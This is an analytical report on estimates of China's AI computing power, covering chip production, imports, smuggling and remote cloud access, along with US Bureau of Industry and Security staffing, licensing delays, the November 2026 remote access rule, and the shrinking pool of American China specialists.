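To test its case against looser export controls, the Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025. It called this assumption "very aggressive" and said it was double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI's later estimate for that year is also 800,000.

Huawei's stockpile probably explains much of the error. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had obtained over 2.9 million dies from TSMC by getting around export controls. An analyst who multiplied SMIC's wafer output by its yield would have missed these dies and the foreign HBM. SemiAnalysis counted the stockpile and projected 805,000 chips. Some lower estimates may also have covered only the 910C.

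The Council's main conclusion did not depend on the lower figure. It calculated that even with 800,000 chips, Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share for 2026 below 4 percent, with an upper bound of 6 percent.

### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest source to count because the sellers are public companies. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so analysts can assign their sales to Chinese buyers with some confidence. They have to guess China's share of the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide and could legally export to China until October 2022. ChinaTalk estimates that share at about 198,000 chips.

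The choice of unit matters more here than the number of chips. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. These chips add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to the total because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has very fast memory and may be better than an H100 at running a trained model for users.

Export licences are a poor guide to deliveries. The United States began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025. By November 2026 only about 40,000 had entered mainland China, according to Grunewald, though a forecaster could reasonably have expected hundreds of thousands. The research firm TrendForce (2026) still described shipments as highly uncertain in August, when the Chinese government was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. TrendForce expected domestic chips to take nearly 90 percent of China's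 high-end AI chip market in 2026. That share covers only one year's market, so Chinese companies could still be making heavy use of foreign chips that they already have or that they rent abroad.

### Diverted chips

Estimates of diversion start with the cases that investigators and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 and gets nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90 percent of that total. In one, employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly sent servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. In the other, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm, although Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them.

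Epoch AI discounts the allegations because some may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then adjusts upward for undiscovered cases. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diversion has been detected, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. For example, if 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent.

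Epoch AI makes a separate estimate from the buyers' side. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so vendors can advertise them, and journalists have interviewed dozens of them. Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 vendors operated in 2024 and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, compared with 530,000 for the method based on diversion cases. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Several cases appear in both calculations, so the two results are not fully independent.

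ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is lower mainly because it assumes that the smuggled chips were older. The two estimates are closer in number of chips, at about 380,000 and 470,000, but Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips diverted in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Both estimates can also change suddenly when new evidence appears. The Supermicro indictment, for example, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

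Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, use similar data to support a much higher estimate, that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Grunewald writes that the Supermicro servers, which Epoch AI counts as 141,000 H100-equivalents, would need over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts could power up to 2.1 million H100-equivalents, well above Epoch AI's upper limit, although the estimate by Nanos and colleagues also covers 2026.

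The trade figures are fallible, although Nanos and colleagues call them infallible. The customs category includes ordinary servers. China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it sent them, so a legal shipment through a third country also creates a mismatch. The price is better evidence. Units from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers but plausible for ones with several AI chips. By this method, the trade was worth at least $11 billion in 2026.

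More detailed evidence covers much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, together worth only $13.4 million. It searched six months of Chinese government records and counted only chips named in them. Chinese financing documents can also reveal who has the chips. According to Grunewald, such documents show that Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot AI disputes this.

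A newer method is to look for traces of the hardware in AI models. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces could show which type of chip a developer used, but not how many it had or whether it bought diverted chips or rented legal ones in Malaysia.

### Remote access

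ChinaTalk's largest figure, about 1 million H100-equivalents for remote access, is one of its least reliable. Zakaria started with data centres that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, especially a large cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, with the American cloud company Oracle. Zakaria then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. The four big American cloud companies would not disclose how much of their compute serves Chinese firms.

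Other estimates are similar or larger. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be adding more than 60 percent to China's computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article relaying the South China Morning Post, puts remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The US government's information was still incomplete in August, when Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that an agency was mapping the arrangements.

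ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is unconvincing because chips in a training run exchange most of their data with other chips in the same data centre, and engineers can send their instructions from anywhere. A reader of the article suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

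Rented compute also differs from owned chips because another government can cut it off. It should count toward an estimate of which models Chinese companies could train this year, but not toward an estimate of what China would have left after a complete break with the United States. A November 2026 US rule on remote access may already have made the estimates for 2027 too high.

### Can the total be checked?

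A day after Zakaria's count, Nick Corvino tried the opposite approach in a companion article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Corvino estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do and then how many chips this work requires:

1. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at all times.
2. Chips in service are busy 55 percent of the time, so these uses need about 431,000.
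3. Training needs another 128,000, which brings the total to about 558,000.
4. Only 20 percent of all Chinese chips are operating at any moment, so China has about 2.8 million.

The result matches Zakaria's almost exactly, but this is weak confirmation because Corvino considers any figure from 10 to 30 percent plausible in the last step. Using 10 percent gives a total of 5.6 million, and using 30 percent gives 1.9 million.

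Corvino's calculation also seems to count idle time twice. It divides 558,000 chips by 20 percent to get the total, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. If 20 percent is the share of chips operating at any moment, only working chips should be divided by it. Corvino's figures imply that about 271,000 chips are working on average, including 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million, half the published total. The published total would be right only if four-fifths of China's chips were in transit, in storage or otherwise out of service.

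A third figure comes from a Chinese government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (1 petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the figure counts 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if it counts 8-bit operations. ChinaTalk's own estimate is equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s for chips inside China, excluding computing power accessed remotely.

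### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

In its December 2026 comparison of looser and tighter US controls, Rhodium Group divides all the AI compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, in China or abroad. A gap of 7x means the United States has seven times as much.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the big US cloud companies. In the second, the United States strictly enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium then varies how quickly Chinese factories increase their output.

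| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through US cloud companies | 7x (the peak) | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x (up from 6x) | 17x | 5x |

The 2027 results depend mainly on access to foreign chips, because Chinese factories can't expand fast enough to replace them by then. For the gap to double from 6x to 12x, Chinese firms must lose half the compute they would otherwise have. Remote access makes up 36 percent of ChinaTalk's estimated total, and losing all of it would widen a 6x gap only to about 9x. The rest of the loss would have to come from H200s and diverted chips not arriving. But if remote access would otherwise grow as fast as ServerNews reports, cutting it off could account for most of the loss.

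American policy and Chinese production are about equally important to how much compute Chinese firms have in 2030. With access to US cloud companies, Chinese firms have 20 percent as much compute as the United States if Chinese production is weak and 33 percent if it is strong. Under strict enforcement, they have 6 or 20 percent. Strong production therefore adds 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy, and cloud access adds about as much, assuming that the American total is the same in both. Rhodium calls production the dominant variable under strict enforcement, and its effect there looks much larger when expressed as a ratio, because strong production cuts the American lead from 17x to 5x, compared with 5x to 3x when Chinese firms have cloud access.

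Epoch AI's work suggests that Rhodium's strong-production case is ambitious. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese memory makers devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, while Nvidia would have made the equivalent of nearly 100 million in 2028. These figures are the yearly outputs of single companies, so they can't be compared directly with Rhodium's ratios. But Chinese firms could hardly reach a fifth of the American total using domestic chips unless other chip designers also grew very quickly.

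Both scenarios assume that the United States stops smuggling and unregulated remote access. If it does not, Chinese firms will have more compute than in either scenario. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two. The cloud scenario also risks double counting, because a chip in Texas that a Chinese company rents could count on both sides of the ratio.

### What chip counts leave out

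Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed its owner can use. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia hardware produced nearly five times as much output with one program for running models as with another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI found that Chinese developers used Western hardware for over 90 percent of 130 notable language models from 2017 to 2024. The count ends before Huawei's output grew, so the share may be lower now.

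A training run spreads its work over thousands of chips, and slow connections leave them waiting for one another. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that all can exchange data at full speed. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, with 384 in its current system and 8,192 in one due at the end of 2026. In the larger system, distant chips have to share connections that can become congested. How much congestion slows training depends on the work and the software, and Huawei doesn't publish the measurements outsiders would need to judge it.

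Estimates based on arithmetic power also undervalue chips with fast memory. The chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028 would equal 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output by memory speed, about three times their share by arithmetic power. Memory speed matters more for running finished models than for training new ones.

In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China ahead in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners far ahead in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. A company with weaker chips needs more chips and more electricity to do the same work, but this is less of a handicap where power is plentiful. Where power is short, new chips may sit idle in a warehouse and still count towards the national total.

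Chip counts also don't measure algorithmic efficiency, the amount of computing a developer needs for a given result. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.79 million hours on H800 chips. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, all of them together could complete that run in about an hour. DeepSeek's figure leaves out failed experiments, and Corvino thinks it may be too low. Even so, China's total computing power does little to limit a single run of that size.

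Chips still matter as methods improve. CNAS (2025) argues that developers with more compute can run more of the experiments that lead to efficient methods, and can use those methods to train larger models. But a lead in chips does not produce an equal lead in models. Goujon and colleagues rate China as level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, although CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro some months behind.

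## Do governments employ enough people who understand Chinese AI and chips?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides case by case whether a company may export AI chips. In April 2026 BIS had about 430 staff, who also handled firearm and commercial satellite exports and the controls on Russia. Public evidence suggests that this is too few to license and inspect AI chips properly. Most other agencies and governments publish so little about their staff that outsiders can't judge whether they have enough specialists.

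### What BIS staff need to know

An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS, where a licensing officer can refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department has 30 days to recommend a decision, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials from the agencies, and then to a second committee if necessary.

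Suppose a company wants to send 100 AI servers to a new data-centre firm in Malaysia. An engineer has to work out whether the chips exceed the technical limits. A licensing officer has to find out who owns the firm, which may mean searching Chinese company registers for a parent with a different name. After delivery, an export control officer posted abroad may visit the data centre to check whether the servers are there. If they are missing, a special agent has to collect evidence that will hold up in court.

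BIS has been particularly short of staff with China expertise. Senate investigators found that the Commerce Department severely lacked China experts and Chinese speakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*. BIS's latest annual report does not give the number of staff who read Chinese, so it is hard to tell whether the shortage has eased.

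The workload had outgrown the licensing staff well before 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared staffing with workload in *Export Controls* (2025). Export Administration, the BIS unit that reviews licences and writes rules, had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, which raised the load from about 114 per post to 174. Most of BIS's new posts went to an office that keeps risky foreign technology, such as Chinese software in cars, out of the United States.

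BIS can't say how many people it needs either. It last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and when the GAO asked what had happened to it, the employees who had worked on it had left. BIS also couldn't show the GAO how it had calculated the number of posts it requests from Congress each year.

### The staff losses of 2025 and 2026

BIS lost nearly a fifth of its total staff and nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg article published in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. News reports disagree about which of the two groups shrank by that much. A similar figure in GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) often adds to the confusion, but it covers the entire Commerce Department.

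| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 19 percent | Fall in the total number of BIS staff since 2024, or 101 people |
| Nearly 20 percent | Share of the 218 people in Export Administration who left, whether or not BIS replaced them |
| 21 percent | Share of Commerce Department staff who left during 2025 |

The first figure is consistent with the GAO's earlier audit. BIS had 585 funded posts at the end of fiscal year 2024, 52 of them vacant, so it employed about 533 people, and 101 is 19 percent of that. The third figure is a poor guide to BIS because the department has more than 40,000 employees, many of whom work on weather and fisheries. The department also hired people, so its workforce shrank by only 14 percent. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren nevertheless cited a loss of "roughly 20%" at the department to help explain BIS's delays.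 She also asked how many people had left BIS itself.

The losses were concentrated in the offices that need the most technical knowledge. About 40 people left Export Administration, and about as many left the office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains. If BIS replaced few of them, these two offices account for about four-fifths of the total loss.

BIS also lost many of its most experienced people. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration changed hands after the start of 2025, and some were held by three different people. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked at BIS for at least a decade, under presidents of both parties. The director responsible for semiconductor licences left, as did several engineers and at least 15 licensing officers. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and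 did not want to change how they worked. That may be true of some, but BIS still has to replace their knowledge of chips.

### Do licences take twice as long as before?

The average export licence took 62 days in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The bureau's figure for 2023, which covers all exports, was 38 days. Many reports say that the average doubled to 76 days in 2025, but that figure isn't comparable with the one for 2023, because it comes from members of the Semiconductor Industry Association and covers chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan in the first half of 2025. The number of applications for 2024 in the table comes from an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026).

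| Year | Applications processed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| 2024 | more than 45,000 | 60 days |
| 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 days |

Nearly all of the increase came in 2024, before the staff losses. BIS handled about a fifth more applications that year than in 2023, with a licensing unit no larger than in 2013.

In 2025 BIS processed about a third fewer applications but took as long as before. Bloomberg's sources put the drop at about 25 percent, and the person familiar with BIS's operations attributed it partly to a 15 percent fall in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. Together these would account for a 25 percent drop if BIS had processed nothing during the shutdown (0.85 × 322 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.75). But BIS writes that the shutdown only slowed its reviews, so there was probably another cause.

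Staff losses are one possible cause of the licensing backlog, and tighter control from the top is another. In early 2025, BIS stopped processing licences for a time. An acting head with little experience of export controls then asked to examine many of them, according to people quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer who became head of BIS later that year, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, several people told Bloomberg. His predecessors rarely dealt with individual applications, and BIS handles more than a hundred a day. The person familiar with BIS's operations agreed that the administration had tightened its control but denied that this had caused a backlog.

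The official average can also hide a backlog because it covers only finished applications. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, finishes 80 in an average of 62 days, and leaves the other 20 waiting for a year. It will report 62 days, although the average wait across all 100 is about 123 days so far. Something like this seems to be happening. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications that have been pending for one to two years, and 56 percent of the companies surveyed said that comparable licences used to take one to three months. These companies want faster approvals, so they have a reason to stress the worst cases.

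Slow licensing has an uncertain effect on AI safety. Delays keep chips out of China as effectively as refusals do, but they also keep chips from buyers in allied countries. If licensing officers spend their time on routine sales to Canada, they have less time to examine a suspicious buyer in Malaysia.

### More money, mainly for enforcement

The administration agrees that BIS has too few enforcement staff. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that "our enforcement resources are spread too thin." Kessler said BIS's investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, and more than their counterparts at similar agencies.

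In March 2025, the White House blocked about $20 million of BIS's funds, more than a tenth of its budget (Axios, *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts*, 2025). By June, the White House was asking for $303 million for BIS for 2026. Congress approved $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). The administration then asked for nearly twice that for 2027.

| | 2026 | Request for 2027 |
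|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Additional engineers and technical experts | – | 38 |

The request contains nearly ten new enforcement posts for each new engineer or technical expert. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, the engineers would decide whether exports needed a licence and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. They would help prosecutors but do little to replace the people who wrote the chip rules and reviewed ordinary licences.

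Enforcement seems to have held up better than licensing. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025) quotes a trade lawyer who had seen no slowdown by mid-2025. BIS agents also helped lead the Supermicro investigation, which required them to follow shipments through several companies in Southeast Asia.

The rise in penalties that BIS often cites, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, is weaker evidence because a few cases can dominate the total. The chip design company Cadence alone paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties for 2025. The number of indictments, which rose from 112 to 162, is a better measure of how much work the agents did, although many of those cases did not involve chips.

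### Checking where chips went

BIS has very few people abroad to check on exported chips. It had 11 export control officers worldwide in April 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove, Huizenga, Meeks, Shreve Celebrate Committee Passage* (2026). Three months later Kessler spoke of 25 enforcement officials overseas, but that figure may include other kinds of staff, new arrivals or unfilled posts. In the 2025 fiscal year BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, and officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of them. With 11 officers, that is nearly 150 checks each, or about three a week.

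In 2024, BIS selected 174 exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one in 10,000, for a check after delivery, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). These figures cover all exports, most of which presumably pose little danger, so they don't show what share of AI chip shipments BIS checked.

The auditors also found that BIS had lost track of some checks. Of the 642 it selected between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in its computer system, and BIS had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases staff failed to put a Chinese company on a watch list after an unsatisfactory check. BIS's managers learned of the overdue checks from the auditors, partly because the computer system cannot send reminders. Better supervision and software would have helped with this problem, but hiring more Chinese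 speakers would not have solved it.

An officer can easily check a small shipment, but not a stock as large as the roughly 50,000 chips that Nvidia once could not find at Megaspeed. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, but *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips. With eight chips to a server, an independent inspector would have to find more than 6,000 servers and read their serial numbers, and the servers could be moved after the visit. The public therefore depends largely on Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the answer, to say where the chips are.

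### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could often rent them in another country. BIS published a rule on 19 November that restricts this and took effect the same day. The fullest account is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule has two main parts:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China.
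2. A supplier needs a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers based in the United States are exempt, provided that the exporter reports the sales.

Computing power is "significant" when it exceeds 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits), so the threshold in H100s is:

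12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers. The table includes the most powerful chip that BIS will consider for sale to China case by case. Such a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
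| Most powerful chip considered for China | just under 21,000 | about 572 |
| B200 | about 39,600 | about 300 |

The threshold is low compared with the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies are thought to rent. A company with 758 H100s could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months, but it would need about ten years to complete a run that takes three months on 32,000 comparable chips. So the rule should cover the clusters that matter most for frontier AI, unless companies can spread their work over many smaller ones.

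BIS tried to prevent this by counting data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, but the lack of fast connections would make it hard to train one large model on them. Running a finished model for customers on separate sites would be much easier.

Officials will need a lot of technical knowledge and knowledge of China to enforce the rule. They have to decide which data centres are linked and which firms have Chinese parent companies, and a data centre that is legal when it opens can need a licence later if it takes on more Chinese customers. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The same chips can often train either a recommendation system or a language model, so an inspector can't tell by looking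 at a server which one the customer is using it for.

The rule will also give BIS more work soon. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters to five countries where no licence was needed before will now have to apply to the unit that lost nearly a fifth of its staff. BIS can reduce the burden by refusing applications quickly, but then it may also block harmless projects.

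The rule also formally removes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including a category for controlling the export of AI model weights. The Trump administration had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

### Who wrote the rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to Stan.

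Agencies normally cooperate. The Commerce Department worked with six other agencies on the 2022 and 2023 chip rules, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024). But Commerce issued those rules as its own, whereas in November 2026 BIS said others had done the writing.

BIS gave no reason for the statement. Its rule-writing unit had shrunk, so it may have lacked people to write the rule. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET had warned in the Bloomberg article that staff cuts would make it harder for BIS to draft rules and foresee their side effects. Alternatively, BIS's leaders may have opposed the rule and wanted to make clear whose idea it was. The rule's detailed provisions on linked data centres and chip factories suggest that someone with technical knowledge worked on it, possibly at BIS. The statement is therefore better evidence that BIS did not control the policy than that it lacked the skills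 to write the rule.

### When leaders don't act on staff advice

The Entity List provides clearer evidence that staff numbers are only part of the problem. BIS added 465 entries in 2023. According to Warren's letter, it added none between October 2025 and late July 2026, although one of the letter's questions refers to four additions in 2026. The letter also cites a Reuters report that the administration had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials considered security risks. If so, officials had already identified these companies, and more analysts would not have got them listed.

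Something similar may have happened with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to firms they own at least half of. Career staff warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Within days, China announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earth magnets and partly justified them by citing the rule. In November, the administration suspended the rule for a year. The person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this account, including the warning.

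BIS has also cut some of the contacts through which its staff learn about technology and other countries' policies. It curtailed staff communication with industry and reduced coordination with allies, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026). Several people told Bloomberg that the office for working with allies on export controls had no staff left by April 2026. BIS answered over 35,000 phone and email enquiries from exporters in 2025, more than the year before, but its staff learn little about how Chinese engineers might get around a limit on chip performance from questions such as how to fill in a form.

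### Other American agencies

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review chip licences independently, so they can make up for some of BIS's gaps. Companies also find them more predictable. In the US-China Business Council survey, 47 percent of respondents thought that the other agencies largely or moderately kept to their procedures and timelines, compared with 30 percent for BIS.

But experts at the other agencies don't always see BIS's reports on the reliability of foreign buyers. BIS stores these reports on a classified website that only a few people at Defense and Energy can open, and Energy's reviewers told the GAO that they don't always know a report exists. Reviewers have sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start the dispute process, in which BIS has to share more information. The government could make better use of its existing experts by giving them access to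 these reports.

The US Defense Department lost about 14 percent of its staff in 2025 and the Energy Department about 19 percent, according to the GAO's 2026 study. These figures cover all staff, so they don't show how many of the people who review chip licences left.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mostly needs skills other than China expertise. Its engineers could download and test Z.ai's GLM-5.2 without knowing much about Chinese politics. They would need a China specialist to judge whether Z.ai will delay its next release, or whether a Chinese regulator could force it to.

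The intelligence agencies may employ more people with Chinese and technical skills than BIS does, but the size and make-up of their staff are secret. BIS's analysts benefit from some of this expertise because they use intelligence reports to choose which shipments to check. Outsiders can't tell whether BIS is short of analysts because the government lacks them or because they work elsewhere in government. The same applies to the officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council who wrote the remote access rule.

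### Britain and the European Union

Britain is clearly strong at testing AI models, as its AI Security Institute showed with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. But the institute's size is a poor measure of Britain's China expertise, because most of its work is running and attacking models. A government can do that very well without knowing which Chinese official to call about the results.

The European Union has no equivalent of BIS. National governments issue export licences, so the Dutch government decides whether ASML may sell a particular machine to a Chinese factory. The Netherlands therefore needs people who understand both chipmaking and China far more than most EU countries do. A count of specialists in Brussels would leave out those working for the Dutch government.

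Allied governments' decisions also affect how well American export controls work. In its annual report, BIS complains that allies' rules still differ from its own, particularly for chipmaking equipment and components. To persuade the Dutch or Japanese government to restrict a machine, American officials have to explain what a Chinese factory could make with it and whether a Chinese supplier could replace it. Dutch and Japanese officials need to know enough to check that explanation, because their own companies would lose the sales.

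## Why are fewer specialists being trained, and can AI translation replace them?

Learning to read Chinese policy documents takes years, and many of today's specialists spent some of those years living in China. Far fewer Americans do so now, according to *America's China Talent Challenge*, a March 2026 report by the US-China Education Trust, a Washington nonprofit that promotes educational exchange.

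A working group of eight scholars and former officials produced the study, and the US Embassy in Beijing paid for it. Between September 2025 and January 2026 the group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, and most of its members went to Beijing in December. More than half of the organisations it lists are universities and study centres, many of which would benefit from more exchanges. The study covers the social sciences and humanities, not technology. The companies the group consulted include Mars, Visa and Johnson & Johnson, but no chipmaker or AI developer.

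### How many Americans study in China?

The Trust's student numbers come from Open Doors, an annual survey of American universities. The table combines Open Doors' figures for China, from *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026), with those for Taiwan, where some universities have moved their programmes.

| Academic year | Americans studying in China | Americans studying in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
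| 2018/19 | 11,639 | 1,270 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 | 451 |
| 2020/21 | 382 | 100 |
| 2021/22 | 211 | 468 |
| 2022/23 | 469 | 1,685 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 | 1,849 |

These figures support the Trust's statement that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year study in China, compared with 11,000 in 2019. They also show a partial recovery. The number in 2023/24 was eight times the low of two years earlier, but only 15 percent of the 2018/19 level. The decline began well before the pandemic. Nearly 15,000 Americans studied in China in 2011/12, the highest number on record, according to The PIE News' *US to face “critical shortage” of expertise on China* (2026).

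Taiwan has made up for little of the drop in Americans studying in China. Between 2018/19 and 2023/24, China lost 9,890 American students and Taiwan gained 579, or about 6 percent of China's loss. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) reports that the number of American students in Taiwan reached a record in 2024/25.

Open Doors counts only US citizens and permanent residents who receive credit from their home institution for their time abroad (Martel, 2024, *U.S. Student Mobility Trends to China*). Its figures therefore leave out Americans who enrol directly in a master's course at Tsinghua, although two of Concordia AI's analysts took their master's degrees in Beijing. The figures also count a summer course the same as a full year. Of all Americans who studied abroad in 2024/25, 62 percent went for the summer or for eight weeks or less. If the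 same share applied to those in China in 2023/24, only about 660 stayed longer.

### Why fewer Americans go

The US government used to pay for much of the serious study. It closed many of its programmes in China during the pandemic, including Fulbright and Boren fellowships, two language programmes and the Peace Corps. As of March 2026, they were still suspended or closed, at least in China. Students could take Chinese government money instead, but many are reluctant to.

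American universities have also reduced their ties with China. Many never reopened their programmes there after the pandemic. Some states have passed laws that restrict dealings with China, and their public universities have cancelled study trips and banned orders of Chinese books and datasets. Universities also subject historians and political scientists to security rules meant for sensitive engineering research.

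China refuses visas to some American scholars because of their work. It has also stopped a few Americans from leaving the country, which frightens students and their parents out of proportion to the risk. The people the Trust consulted described incidents involving American students and scholars as extremely rare, and many Chinese departments still want to host them. But official warnings about espionage have made some Chinese institutions less willing.

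Many students also believe that spending time in China will prevent them from getting a security clearance and therefore a government career. Rosie Levine, who runs the Trust, told The PIE News that there is no "clear evidence" that it hurts an applicant's chances. Applicants may still have to wait longer, which is a drawback for someone with another job offer. The Trust heard about these fears in its consultations but gives no approval rates or waiting times. Agencies could largely settle the matter by publishing these figures for applicants who have and have not studied in China.

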